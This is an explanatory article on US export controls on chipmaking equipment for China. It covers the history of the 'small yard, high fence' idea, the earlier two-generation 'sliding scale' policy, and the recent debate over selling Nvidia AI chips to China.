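# Small Yard, High Fence and the Largest Possible Lead: US Goals for Chipmaking-Equipment Controls on China

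## What are chipmaking-equipment controls, and what can they be aimed at?

Chipmaking-equipment controls are export rules that restrict the sale of machines that make computer chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all apply them to China, and the US controls are the most comprehensive. The controls are meant to slow China's production of advanced chips, which artificial intelligence and many modern weapons depend on. Two ideas have shaped the US controls. One, known as "small yard, high fence", is to restrict few technologies but restrict them strictly. The other, which the Biden administration adopted in September 2022, is to keep as large a lead as possible over China in advanced chips.

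### How a fab makes a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. A fab, or fabrication plant, builds many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition machine lays a film over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that coating. The fab then develops the coating, which removes parts of it, and an etching machine cuts away the film that is no longer covered. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Between these steps, cleaning machines remove contamination and metrology machines measure the result.

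Chipmaking tools must be extremely precise. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) describes deposition machines that build films one atomic layer at a time, and etching machines that must stop at the right atomic layer across billions of features. (Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, and gave this testimony to Congress in favour of tighter controls.) A typical fab holds about 1,200 such tools, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, and takes three to five years to build.

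Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it by a length, such as 28nm or 7nm. The length once matched a feature of the transistor and no longer matches anything physical, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process, with more transistors in the same area and less power for the same computation. These node names apply to logic chips, the processors that compute. Memory chips are measured differently. For NAND memory, which stores files, the measure is the number of layers stacked in the chip. US rules set separate thresholds for logic and for the two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND, and a chip beyond its threshold is an advanced-node chip. Older chips remain in demand for cars, factory machinery and many weapons.

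Lithography machines come in three broad classes:

- Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, vaporise droplets of tin with a laser to produce the light that prints the finest patterns, and no fab in China can buy one.
- Immersion DUV machines print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, which sharpens the image, and the less advanced models among them are the best lithography that China can still buy.
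- Older "dry" machines project their light through air and print coarser patterns.

Advanced fabs also use less advanced machines. McGuire notes that DUV lithography patterns most layers of every modern chip, including chips that need EUV for their finest layers. Much of the deposition, etching and cleaning equipment in an advanced fab would also be useful in an older one. Officials call such equipment "node-agnostic". It is the main reason controls on chipmaking are hard to design, because it is often impossible to tell from a machine what its owner will make with it.

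### Who makes the equipment

McGuire puts equipment at 70 to 80% of the capital spending on an advanced fab. Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20 to 30%, which is consistent, but both draw on the same engineering newsletter, *Construction Physics*. A country that cannot buy the machines therefore cannot get far by spending on buildings and engineers.

Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report on sales to China published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025. Three of them are American. Applied Materials makes most kinds of tool except lithography, Lam Research makes tools for etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA specialises in measurement and inspection. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, competes with Lam and Applied across much of their range. The fifth, ASML, has about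 83% of the lithography market, and its rivals Canon and Nikon sell mainly for older nodes. The same five firms led the industry in 2024 and 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market and 14% of their home market in 2023. Both shares had more than doubled since 2020, mostly in tools other than lithography. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably reach only the 90nm node, which dates from 2004. The five leading equipment firms also depend on Chinese customers, who paid them $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their revenue, so every extension of the controls costs revenue for companies that Washington wants to keep ahead.

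The market's structure also limits what the United States can do alone. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam may be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron. Washington has responded with diplomacy and by claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made tools that contain American technology, though it has so far exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

### What a license requirement does

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its mission, as stated in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, and includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Its main instrument is the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what may leave the country, who may receive it and for what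 purpose.

Most of these rules require a company to get a license from the Bureau before making certain kinds of sales. The requirement also covers re-export from a third country and transfer within the destination country, so a Chinese fab may need an American license to resell a machine to another fab in China.

How strictly a license requirement limits exports depends on the review policy that goes with it. Under a policy of denial, the Bureau refuses applications. Under a presumption of denial, it normally refuses them but can make exceptions. Under case-by-case review, it considers each application without a presumed outcome. Some buyers, including American and allied companies with fabs in China, get a presumption of approval. In December 2020, the United States put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, under a license requirement but with a permissive review policy, and the House Select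 Committee on the CCP found that the Bureau continued to grant licenses for equipment.

### Tool, site or organisation

An exporter may need a license for chipmaking equipment because of what the machine is, where it will be used, or who is buying it.

Controls can be aimed at a **type of tool**. The Commerce Control List describes thousands of products in technical terms and gives each description a code. If the entry for a certain deposition machine requires a license for China, every sale of that machine to China needs one, whoever the buyer is. This is a countrywide control. To tell whether it needs a license, the seller only has to know its own product and the destination.

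The difficulty is describing advanced tools in a way that excludes ordinary ones. One entry in the October 2022 rules covered deposition machines "capable of" filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. A commenter pointed out that fabs had used such tungsten machines for more than two decades, at the 90nm node and above. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) narrowed the wording in response. It also dropped an entry for machines that lay a thin film of cobalt, after hearing that fabs used them widely for 65nm chips.

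A control can be aimed at **the use or site**, so that whether a sale needs a license depends on what the receiving fab makes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knows the item will help make chips at a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips. The Bureau normally refuses these licenses. One exception allows case-by-case review where a foreign product outside the rule would do the same job.

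Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a "facility" in this rule is a building, so each building on a company's campus counts separately, as ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* points out. But if an advanced production line shares a building with an older one, the rule covers the whole building, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022).

Sellers therefore have to find out what goes on inside a customer's plant. Equipment makers asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to publish a list of the fabs in question, because two sellers could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. The Bureau replied that it generally preferred to name the fabs too and would add them to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and sellers would still have to check.

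Controls can be aimed at named organisations through the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that need a license to receive specified American goods. The list began in 1997 with a focus on weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explains that many listed organisations need a license for everything under US jurisdiction, that others need one only for certain goods, and that each entry has its own review policy.

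Controls on sites or organisations are fab-specific, meaning they apply because of the fab that will receive the machine rather than the machine itself.

### One etching machine, three fabs

Suppose an American company wants to sell an ordinary etching machine in China. The machine falls under 3B991, a Commerce Control List entry for chipmaking equipment not covered by the stricter entry 3B001. Equipment under 3B991 generally needs no license for China. The machine could go to any of three fabs. Company A runs an advanced fab and, in a separate building, an older fab that makes only older chips. Company B, which has no connection with Company A, runs a fab that also makes only older chips. Company A is on the Entity List, on terms that cover all American goods, and Company B is not. The table covers each kind of control separately.

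| What the control is aimed at | Company A's advanced fab | Company A's older fab | Company B's fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | No license, since no countrywide entry covers the machine | No license | No license |
| Use or site | License, normally refused | No license, if the seller knows that the building makes only older chips | No license, on the same condition |
| Named organisation | License | License if the fab is a division of Company A; not automatically if it is a separate subsidiary | No license |

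The control on tool types treats all three fabs alike. If the Bureau moved the machine to a countrywide entry, all three sales would need a license, including the one to Company B, whose chips may not concern anyone in the US government.

The site control applies regardless of who owns the fab, but it depends heavily on what the seller knows. If the seller cannot tell whether Company B's fab makes advanced-node chips, it needs a license for this machine, just as it would if it knew the fab made them.

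For the Entity List, the doubtful case is Company A's older fab, because coverage depends on whether the fab is separately incorporated. A listing covers a company's branches and operating divisions but not, automatically, its separately incorporated subsidiaries, which are different legal entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security still warns sellers to make sure that such a subsidiary is not acting as a front. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed parties own 50% or more, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade deal with China. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so for now a listing still does not automatically cover subsidiaries.

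The controls overlap. A sale needs a license if any one of them requires it, with a few exceptions to avoid duplication. For listed fabs marked "Footnote 5", the terms of the listing apply instead of the site control.

Company B could still buy the machine lawfully and then pass it to Company A. The transfer would need a license, but the American seller may never learn of it. When a commenter raised this problem, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that suppliers usually have staff on site and that certain licenses require a Chinese import certificate. The certificate requirement is little help when the original sale needed no license.

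### How far ahead, and how widely

The United States must first choose a goal for its lead over China. It might aim to stay a fixed distance ahead, usually about two generations of chips, and stop restricting older equipment as the frontier moves. Or it might aim for the largest lead it can get. It must then choose the means, which depends on whether licenses for particular fabs are enough to meet that goal or whether a tool has to be kept from the whole country.

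The size of the lead a government wants does not determine whether its controls should be countrywide or fab-specific. A government content with a two-generation lead might still restrict a tool countrywide if buyers could easily move it from one fab to another. A government that wanted the largest possible lead might manage with fab-specific controls if China's advanced fabs were few, well known and easy to watch. McGuire thinks they are not, because China builds fabs too quickly, and under corporate structures too tangled, for any list of names to keep up. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose narrower controls and in 2023 described its method as a "scalpel approach". It conceded in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

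## What does "small yard, high fence" mean, and where did the idea come from?

"Small yard, high fence" is a rule of thumb for export controls. The yard stands for what a government restricts, and the fence for how strictly it does so. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase a slogan of US policy on China. He told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the United States was "protecting our foundational technologies with a small yard and high fence" (Sullivan, 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*).

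The scope of controls (the yard) and their strictness (the fence) can vary separately. US controls on trade with allies were long a large yard with a low fence. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Robert Gates (2010), then defense secretary, complained that officials reviewed tens of thousands of applications to export to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95% of them. The license requirement on SMIC, with its permissive review policy, was a small yard with a low fence. Advocates of a small yard and high fence reject the broad Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc as a model.

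### Where the phrase came from

The idea is decades older than the phrase. Congress first tried to limit the number of controlled items in a 1969 law, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991). That law was also the first to ask officials to consider whether a buyer could get the item from another country. Both reforms achieved little, and by the mid-1980s American companies were complaining that U.S. export controls were losing them customers in friendly countries.

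A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, then examined the whole system. Its report, *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), found that the controls covered too many products and technologies to administer. Companies had filed 122,606 license applications in 1985. The panel's consultants reviewed 1,618 of them and found that only about 13% concerned very sensitive items. Nine in ten individual applications were for exports to non-communist countries. The panel wanted what "small yard, high fence" now describes, which is shorter control lists that are enforced more firmly, in this case by America's allies.

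Two months after the report came out, news broke that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had illegally sold the Soviet Union an advanced machine tool. American investigators linked the sale to the much quieter submarine propellers the Soviets had begun to build. Wallerstein and Snyder think the affair ended any serious prospect of looser controls under President Reagan.

The fence metaphor appeared in a 1995 report about secrecy rather than exports. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* urged the department to build "high fences around narrow areas", which meant guarding a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and reducing or ending secrecy around the rest.

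Gates applied the idea to export controls in April 2010, after President Obama had ordered a review of them. He argued for a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". His deputy, William Lynn, had made the same case to the aerospace industry a week earlier, and *Gates Pushes Arms Export Fixes* (2010) summed it up as "Higher walls around fewer things". According to the Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*, people often described the reform as "higher fences around fewer items".

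The word "yard", which is in none of these versions, appears in *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article by Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, who both worked at Washington think tanks. The article credits Gates with the exact phrase "small yard, high fence". Those words are not in his prepared speech of 2010, though he may have used them on another occasion. The idea is certainly as much his as anyone's, but the wording is harder to trace. Laskai and Sacks clearly defined the phrase as being selective about which technologies to protect and aggressive in protecting them.

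Laskai and Sacks were arguing against the Trump administration, which was then considering ways to separate the American and Chinese technology industries altogether. They accepted that some barriers were necessary but objected to broad ones, because they thought American companies depended on Chinese customers, researchers and suppliers to stay ahead.

*Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (Triolo, 2026) dates the official version to a series of speeches Sullivan gave in the autumn of 2022. By the time Sullivan spoke at Brookings in April 2023, the United States had imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing was calling them a "technology blockade". Sullivan rejected that description, calling the controls tailored measures and pointing out that US-China trade had set a record the year before. His "small yard" covered more than export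 controls, since he also mentioned screening foreign investment in the United States and planned limits on American investment abroad.

### Why keep the yard small

Gates's main reason was that officials have limited time. When he became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1982, his job included tracking Soviet purchases of restricted American technology. The list was so long that his staff could not keep up with it, and they spent time on things "you could buy at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. The lists also tended to grow. The 1987 panel found no effective process for removing items that had stopped mattering. An office in the Commerce Department was supposed to identify goods that the Soviet bloc could already get elsewhere, so that the government could stop restricting them. In four years it completed 20 assessments, and only three led to even a preliminary decision to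 lift controls.

The panel also thought that most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods. Its short list included very fast computers and advanced equipment for making dense computer chips. If the panel was right, a government can drop most of its controls and keep most of the benefit.

Broad controls also reduce sales, which fund research. CSIS's *Walk the Line* traces this argument to William Perry, defense secretary in the 1990s. Perry saw that the military had come to depend on computing and communications technology from private companies, which made most of their money elsewhere. Keeping those companies healthy meant letting them export. Laskai and Sacks applied the same reasoning to China. They wrote that American chip companies put a major part of their profits from China back into research, and that equipment makers such as Applied Materials also gained from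 working closely with Chinese customers.

The size of the cost is less certain. In the 1987 panel's survey, 52% of 170 companies reported losing sales in the previous year, mainly because of export controls. These were the companies' own impressions, and they have an interest in looser rules. A consultant to the panel estimated that the controls cost the US economy a total of $9.3 billion in 1985.

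Those figures are a poor guide to the cost of controls on China. The Soviet bloc bought less than 1% of American exports in 1985, so the panel worried mostly about sales that companies lost in friendly countries because of delays and paperwork. Washington could control fewer goods and win back business without selling much more to its adversary. Today the leading equipment makers depend heavily on Chinese customers. Most of the money at stake comes from China itself, so a smaller yard saves money chiefly by letting China buy more.

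A small yard may also be easier for allies to accept. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare the Cold War controls with today's in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and argue that foreign firms and governments are more likely to cooperate if they expect little disruption to their trade. Gates gave an example of the disruption that broader controls can cause allies. A British military transport plane sat disabled in Australia for hours, although a spare part was available, because American law required the Australians to ask permission before making the repair.

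The last reason is that buyers can turn to a foreign supplier, in which case an American restriction doesn't keep the product from the adversary. Such restrictions can also drive away customers they weren't aimed at. The 1987 panel found that controls on analytic instruments had cost American exporters about 10% of the value of their exports. Gates said that some European satellite makers advertised their products as free of US export controls.

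### Why build the fence high

The case for strictness depends on what a leak would do. The 1987 panel judged that losing a few controlled items usually mattered little. The Soviets might take an imported chip apart, but copying it was generally unproductive. Manufacturing equipment was different because a few machines, which the panel called "keystone equipment", could produce large quantities of other hardware. A fence that stops nine-tenths of smuggled chips is mostly effective, but if it lets through a tenth of smuggled chipmaking machines, those machines can go on producing chips for years.

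That argument applies less well to equipment for a modern fab. A single lathe could help a Soviet shipyard, but a fab needs hundreds of different tools, along with spare parts and people who know how to run them. One smuggled etching machine is much less useful without the rest of the production line. Smuggling is a greater danger if a fab lacks only a few tools and can get everything else.

A high fence also needs allies. The panel warned in 1987 that the United States no longer had a monopoly on most advanced technology with both civilian and military uses, and that controls would fail unless other producers joined in. A small yard makes a high fence easier to maintain, because officials can give each item more attention and allies have fewer sales to give up. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that any government can keep the list short for long, and the China controls did grow after 2022.

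### What belongs in the yard

Authors who favour a small yard have proposed several tests for what to put in it. The strictest came from another National Academies panel, which considered whether the government should restrict university research to keep it from the Soviet Union. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recommended leaving research open unless the technology met all of the following conditions:

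- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between a scientific discovery and its use.
- It has direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country that protects the technology equally well.

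Research on monoclonal antibodies did not qualify for limits because the panel saw no military advantage in it. Aerodynamic design had obvious military value but was developing too slowly to qualify. Part of microelectronics was the clearest example of a field that might need some limits.

The panel wrote these tests for laboratories, but they also sort chipmaking tools fairly well. EUV lithography machines pass easily because the tests cover production techniques and one company in an allied country makes all the machines. An ordinary etching machine does worse because its military value is indirect and Tokyo Electron can supply something similar. An American restriction on it would meet the last condition only if Japan imposed an equally strict one.

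Gates used a looser version. He wanted to protect the "crown jewels" that gave the American military its technological advantage, especially those that no foreign company or government could duplicate. An item would move to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive. Laskai and Sacks asked which technologies mattered most to national security and where China was furthest behind, since they expected it to be most tempted to steal technology in those areas. For chipmaking equipment, the answer to the second question is lithography, where Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress.

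Sullivan's test, whether a technology "could tilt the military balance", sounds reasonable but is hard to apply. The 1987 panel had spent a long time on the same problem. *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, a chapter of its report, describes three hypothetical officials who all try to restrict exports that add to Soviet military strength. One restricts only items that go directly into military systems. Another also restricts automated production lines, even those for harmless products, because factories matter in war. A third stops sales of subsidised grain, because cheap food frees Soviet money for weapons. The panel gave up looking for a better general criterion and recommended restricting only technologies that people could easily identify with military uses.

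Most chipmaking equipment does not fit that description, because the same machine can make chips for phones and for missiles. To include such equipment, a government has to decide how advanced the chips must be before it restricts the machine. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy and wants narrower controls, argues that the Biden administration never settled this. The October 2022 rules treated logic chips at 16nm or 14nm as advanced, while the leading chipmakers were already producing at 7nm and 5nm. "Advanced" therefore meant something different in the rules than in the industry, though this does not prove that the threshold was wrong, since an older chip may still be useful in a weapon.

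### A yard of technologies or a yard of users

The phrase also doesn't specify what kind of thing the yard contains. Gates proposed two lists, one of controlled items and another of banned end users such as terrorist organisations and rogue states. Laskai and Sacks likewise had separate tests for Chinese investors and research partners. They would look at a company's owners, management and military contracts, but give little weight to the presence of a Communist Party office, since companies in China often need one to get through the bureaucracy.

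At Brookings, Sullivan described the controls mainly in terms of technology. He said they covered "a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries", and did not mention particular companies or factories. Taken literally, this describes a countrywide control. But he also said that the United States was "not cutting off trade", and a government can preserve more trade by exempting buyers who pose little danger. The October 2022 rules that he was defending restricted some sales countrywide and others only to certain buyers.

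Manufacturing equipment makes the choice harder. Lind and Mastanduno point out that when Cold War controls covered finished products, such as computers, officials could more easily tell civilian buyers from military ones. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention to the know-how for making those products. Civilian and military industries relied on the same know-how, so they became harder to tell apart. A fab with no connection to an army may still make chips that end up in its weapons. A yard drawn around dangerous users therefore has to include fabs run by ordinary businesses, because of the chips they can make.

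Suppose 50 fabs in China use a certain deposition machine. Five make advanced-node chips and 45 make older ones. Each fab wants to buy ten of the machines this year, all from American companies. These invented numbers illustrate how differently three small yards would work.

| What the yard contains | Sales of this machine blocked | Other sales blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, for any buyer in China | 500 | None |
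| The five advanced fabs, for any American equipment | 50 | All other American equipment for those five fabs |
| The machine, but only for the five advanced fabs | 50 | None |

Supporters of each version could fairly call it a small yard. The first covers a single type of tool, but it blocks ten times as many sales of that tool as the others. The second covers only five buyers, but they need so many other tools that it can block many sales the first would allow. The third blocks the least trade but needs the most information, because the seller has to check both the machine and the fab.

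Gates's point about limited enforcement supports the countrywide ban, because that ban applies regardless of what each fab makes. Under either of the other versions, the ordinary fabs can lawfully receive 450 machines a year. If one in ten of those were later moved to advanced fabs, the advanced fabs would get 45 machines a year, compared with the 50 that the control was meant to deny them.

The other reasons for a small yard favour sparing the ordinary fabs, at least for this machine. American companies would keep 450 of their 500 sales. If Japanese companies sold a similar machine in similar numbers, the Japanese government would have to ask them to give up 50 sales instead of 500. And only five fabs would urgently need a replacement from Chinese toolmakers, compared with all 50 fabs under a countrywide ban.

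## How did the United States pursue a relative lead before 2022, and who defends that goal now?

A government that wants a relative lead has to keep changing its limits. If it aims to stay two generations ahead, and the world's best fabs advance by one generation, it can let its competitor buy tools one generation better than before. Export-control specialists call this the "sliding scale". The United States was applying it to chipmaking equipment by 2001 and began to move away from it in 2018. Sullivan rejected the approach in September 2022. Some specialists still defend it, and the second Trump administration has used much of the same reasoning to justify selling AI chips to China.

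### How the sliding scale worked

The fullest account from the time is GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), for which Congress's auditors interviewed more than 170 people and toured fabs in China. In March 2001, the head of export controls at the Commerce Department and a senior Pentagon official told them that the government tried to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial production. The regulations did not state this aim. When the auditors circulated a draft, the Commerce, Defense and State departments all denied that it was policy, but Commerce's detailed comments acknowledged that the department limited certain exports to two generations behind the state of the art.

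The regulations listed the tools that needed a license for China, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and ion implantation, as well as test equipment and the masks that carry a circuit pattern. The stated policy was to approve most applications, but to review more closely or refuse those for items that would directly help the Chinese military in areas such as electronic warfare. Officials applied the two-generation gap when they decided on individual applications.

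Chipmakers then counted generations by the size of the smallest features on a chip, in microns (a micron is 1,000 nanometres). The standard sizes ran 0.5, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 microns, and each step down was a new generation. The industry regarded 0.13 microns as the state of the art in 2001, so a fab two generations behind was making 0.25-micron chips. The threshold for needing a license was much older, at 0.5 microns. Together, the published threshold and the unwritten practice sorted lithography machines roughly like this:

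| Finest features the machine could print | Sale to China around 2001 |
|---|---|
| Coarser than 0.5 microns | No license |
| 0.5 to 0.25 microns | License, usually approved with conditions |
| Finer than 0.25 microns | License, refused in principle, though officials made exceptions |

The United States changed its license threshold for lithography machines through international agreement. In 1996 it set up the Wassenaar Arrangement with 32 other countries, whose members agree on common lists of sensitive goods but each decide what to sell. After the members' meeting of December 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003) lowered the American threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 microns. Machines that no longer met the threshold moved to 3B991, a looser entry that generally requires no license for China. A later revision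 lowered the threshold from 95nm to 45nm, which Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) justified by advances in lithography and in the chips that mattered to the military.

The same revision also narrowed a separate limit on the light a machine uses, from wavelengths shorter than 245nm to wavelengths shorter than 193nm. Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193nm, so the new limit did not cover them. Few people would have worried about this in 2015, but McGuire now counts some of these machines among the tools China needs to make advanced chips.

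Officials could also approve more advanced equipment without changing any rule. In 2001 the California company ETEC lost an order from SMIC for a machine that made masks for 0.35-micron chips. The license took so long that SMIC bought a Swedish machine instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale to SMIC of a better ETEC model, for 0.25-micron chips.

### Why the gap shrank anyway

The practice did not keep China two generations behind. Chinese fabs were five generations behind American ones in 1986, but GAO found that the best of them were one generation behind or less by 2001. The Defense Department disputed this, citing a SMIC press release and a RAND study that relied on 1997 data. GAO's account is more convincing because its auditors collected their figures from the fabs themselves.

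Even so, the size of the gap depended on what officials compared. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put the commercial state of the art in 2001 at 0.18 microns rather than 0.13, which would mean that a Chinese fab that could make 0.18-micron chips was not behind. China's best fab was also not representative of its industry as a whole. GAO's follow-up report, *Export Controls* (2008), found SMIC making 65nm chips while American companies made 45nm ones, still a gap of one generation. But an industry estimate for 2006 put 82% of China's capacity four to seven generations behind, and only about 7% within one generation.

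One reason for the failure is that the United States refused very little. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, it reviewed applications to sell China nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials. It denied only 0.4% of the equipment by value, so the sliding scale cost exporters little.

Other countries were also willing to sell. The auditors found that no other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a concern. In 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell a specialised deposition machine to a research institute in Hebei, in case the Chinese military got hold of it. A German company sold the institute an equivalent machine.

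Licenses usually came with conditions, such as a minimum feature size for the chips a machine could make, but American officials rarely checked compliance. They had not checked on any chipmaking equipment in China in the five years before the 2002 report. A 2004 agreement with Beijing allowed more inspections, but these remained limited. Of the 1,466 licenses the Commerce Department approved for equipment and materials from 2002 to 2007, 903 called for a check after delivery. The department would not let the auditors publish how many checks had taken place.

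Exceptions for trusted owners could also fail if an owner sold its fab. The Commerce Department told the auditors that it had approved more sophisticated equipment for the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies. One such subsidiary was Motorola's fab in Tianjin, which SMIC bought in 2003.

Better licensing and more inspections might have fixed some of these problems, but a deeper weakness was that nobody had worked out why the gap should be two generations. GAO found that since 1987 the government had not completed a study of whether China could buy such equipment elsewhere, and that it had never assessed the combined effect of its approvals on national security. The military case for a two-generation gap was not obvious either. The F-22, then the newest American fighter, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations older than what Chinese fabs could make. A gap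 of that size would not deny China such chips, though GAO's experts thought China struggled to turn good components into working weapons.

### The departures of 2018 to 2020

The first Trump administration stopped treating the distance from the frontier as the main test. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. According to McGuire, it was the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American equipment this way, and it nearly went out of business. The restriction covered both old and new tools, so it made no difference how advanced Jinhua was. The department said it was concerned that Jinhua's output would threaten the American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems.

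In 2019 the administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML ship EUV machines to anyone in China. EUV was then the newest kind of lithography, so the ban at first looked like the old sliding scale, under which older generations eventually became available to China. ASML began shipping a more advanced generation of EUV machine in late 2023, but the Dutch government still does not let it ship the older one to China.

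The listing of SMIC in December 2020 was a compromise. All American goods sold to SMIC needed a license, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below, including EUV technology. It would consider everything else case by case. SMIC could therefore hope to equip a 14nm line, three generations behind the 5nm chips that TSMC, the leading chipmaker in Taiwan, was already producing. That resembles a relative lead, except that the rule named a fixed node and would not loosen as TSMC advanced unless officials rewrote it.

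The word "uniquely" greatly weakened the restriction. Much of the equipment in an advanced fab can also make older chips, so it is not uniquely required for advanced ones. EUV machines are uniquely required, but SMIC could not buy them anyway. Unsurprisingly, given that wording, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Bureau was still granting equipment licenses for SMIC. McGuire nevertheless believes that the listing left SMIC less advanced than it would have been with unrestricted access.

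### The case for a relative lead

Within days of Sullivan's speech, William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under President Clinton, complained in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had ignored the cost to technology companies that rely on export revenue. He feared that a return to Cold War controls would most hurt these companies, which the United States was counting on for future innovations.

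Sales to China matter far more to equipment makers now than they did when the sliding scale was in use. In 2001 Applied Materials earned about 2% of its revenue there and expected the share to reach 20% over the following decade. By 2024 China accounted for 39% of the revenue of the five leading equipment firms. A sliding scale lets these companies keep selling their older products in China and spend some of the profit on developing the next generation. A fixed limit restricts more of their products as technology improves. How much research would be lost as a result is hard to estimate. Reinsch gave no figure, and GAO found in 2002 that the Commerce Department had never studied the effect of its controls on the equipment industry.

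A relative lead may also keep the buyer dependent. A fab that can buy a good foreign tool has little reason to risk its production on a worse Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers get fewer sales and less experience. Market figures give this argument some support. According to GAO, Chinese toolmakers supplied about 3% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2006. In 2023, after the United States had tightened its controls for several years, they supplied 14%, more than double their share in 2020.

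But China did not need American controls to start replacing foreign suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a plan the Chinese government adopted in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. In 2008 Chinese companies already had advanced etching machines on trial at fabs such as SMIC. By 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that etching machines equivalent to the American ones it controlled were available in China. China developed these machines while the United States was approving most equipment sales. Open sales probably slow such substitution, but they did not prevent it.

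The third argument is that a known limit provokes less retaliation. If Beijing can predict which products will become available and when, it has less to gain from punishing American companies. The old practice is poor evidence for this, because the limit was never public. Even American exporters complained that they could not tell why officials approved some sales and refused others.

Recent events fit the argument better. The month after the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its September 2025 rule on affiliates of listed firms, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which many industries need, and Washington soon suspended the rule. Beijing does not respond to every new control that way. When Congress moved to add three sets of chip restrictions to the annual defence bill in July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026)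 reported a protest. The rare-earth episode suggests that sudden, wide restrictions are risky, but it does not show that Beijing would accept a permanent two-generation gap just because Washington had announced it in advance.

### The argument returns for AI chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American export limits. It reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August President Trump called the chip obsolete and announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

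In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time the government would take 25% (Roll Call, 2026). He excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its licensing policy for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. The administration has stuck to this reasoning. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent maintained that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, 2026).

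This is a relative lead of about one generation, half the lead officials used to seek in chipmaking equipment. The dependence argument also sets a minimum quality for the chips, since nobody will depend on a chip worse than the ones they can make. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that the best American AI chip was five times better than China's best, which left plenty of room for a product between the two. As Chinese chips improve, the United States has to sell better ones to keep its customers, even if its own best chips have not improved.

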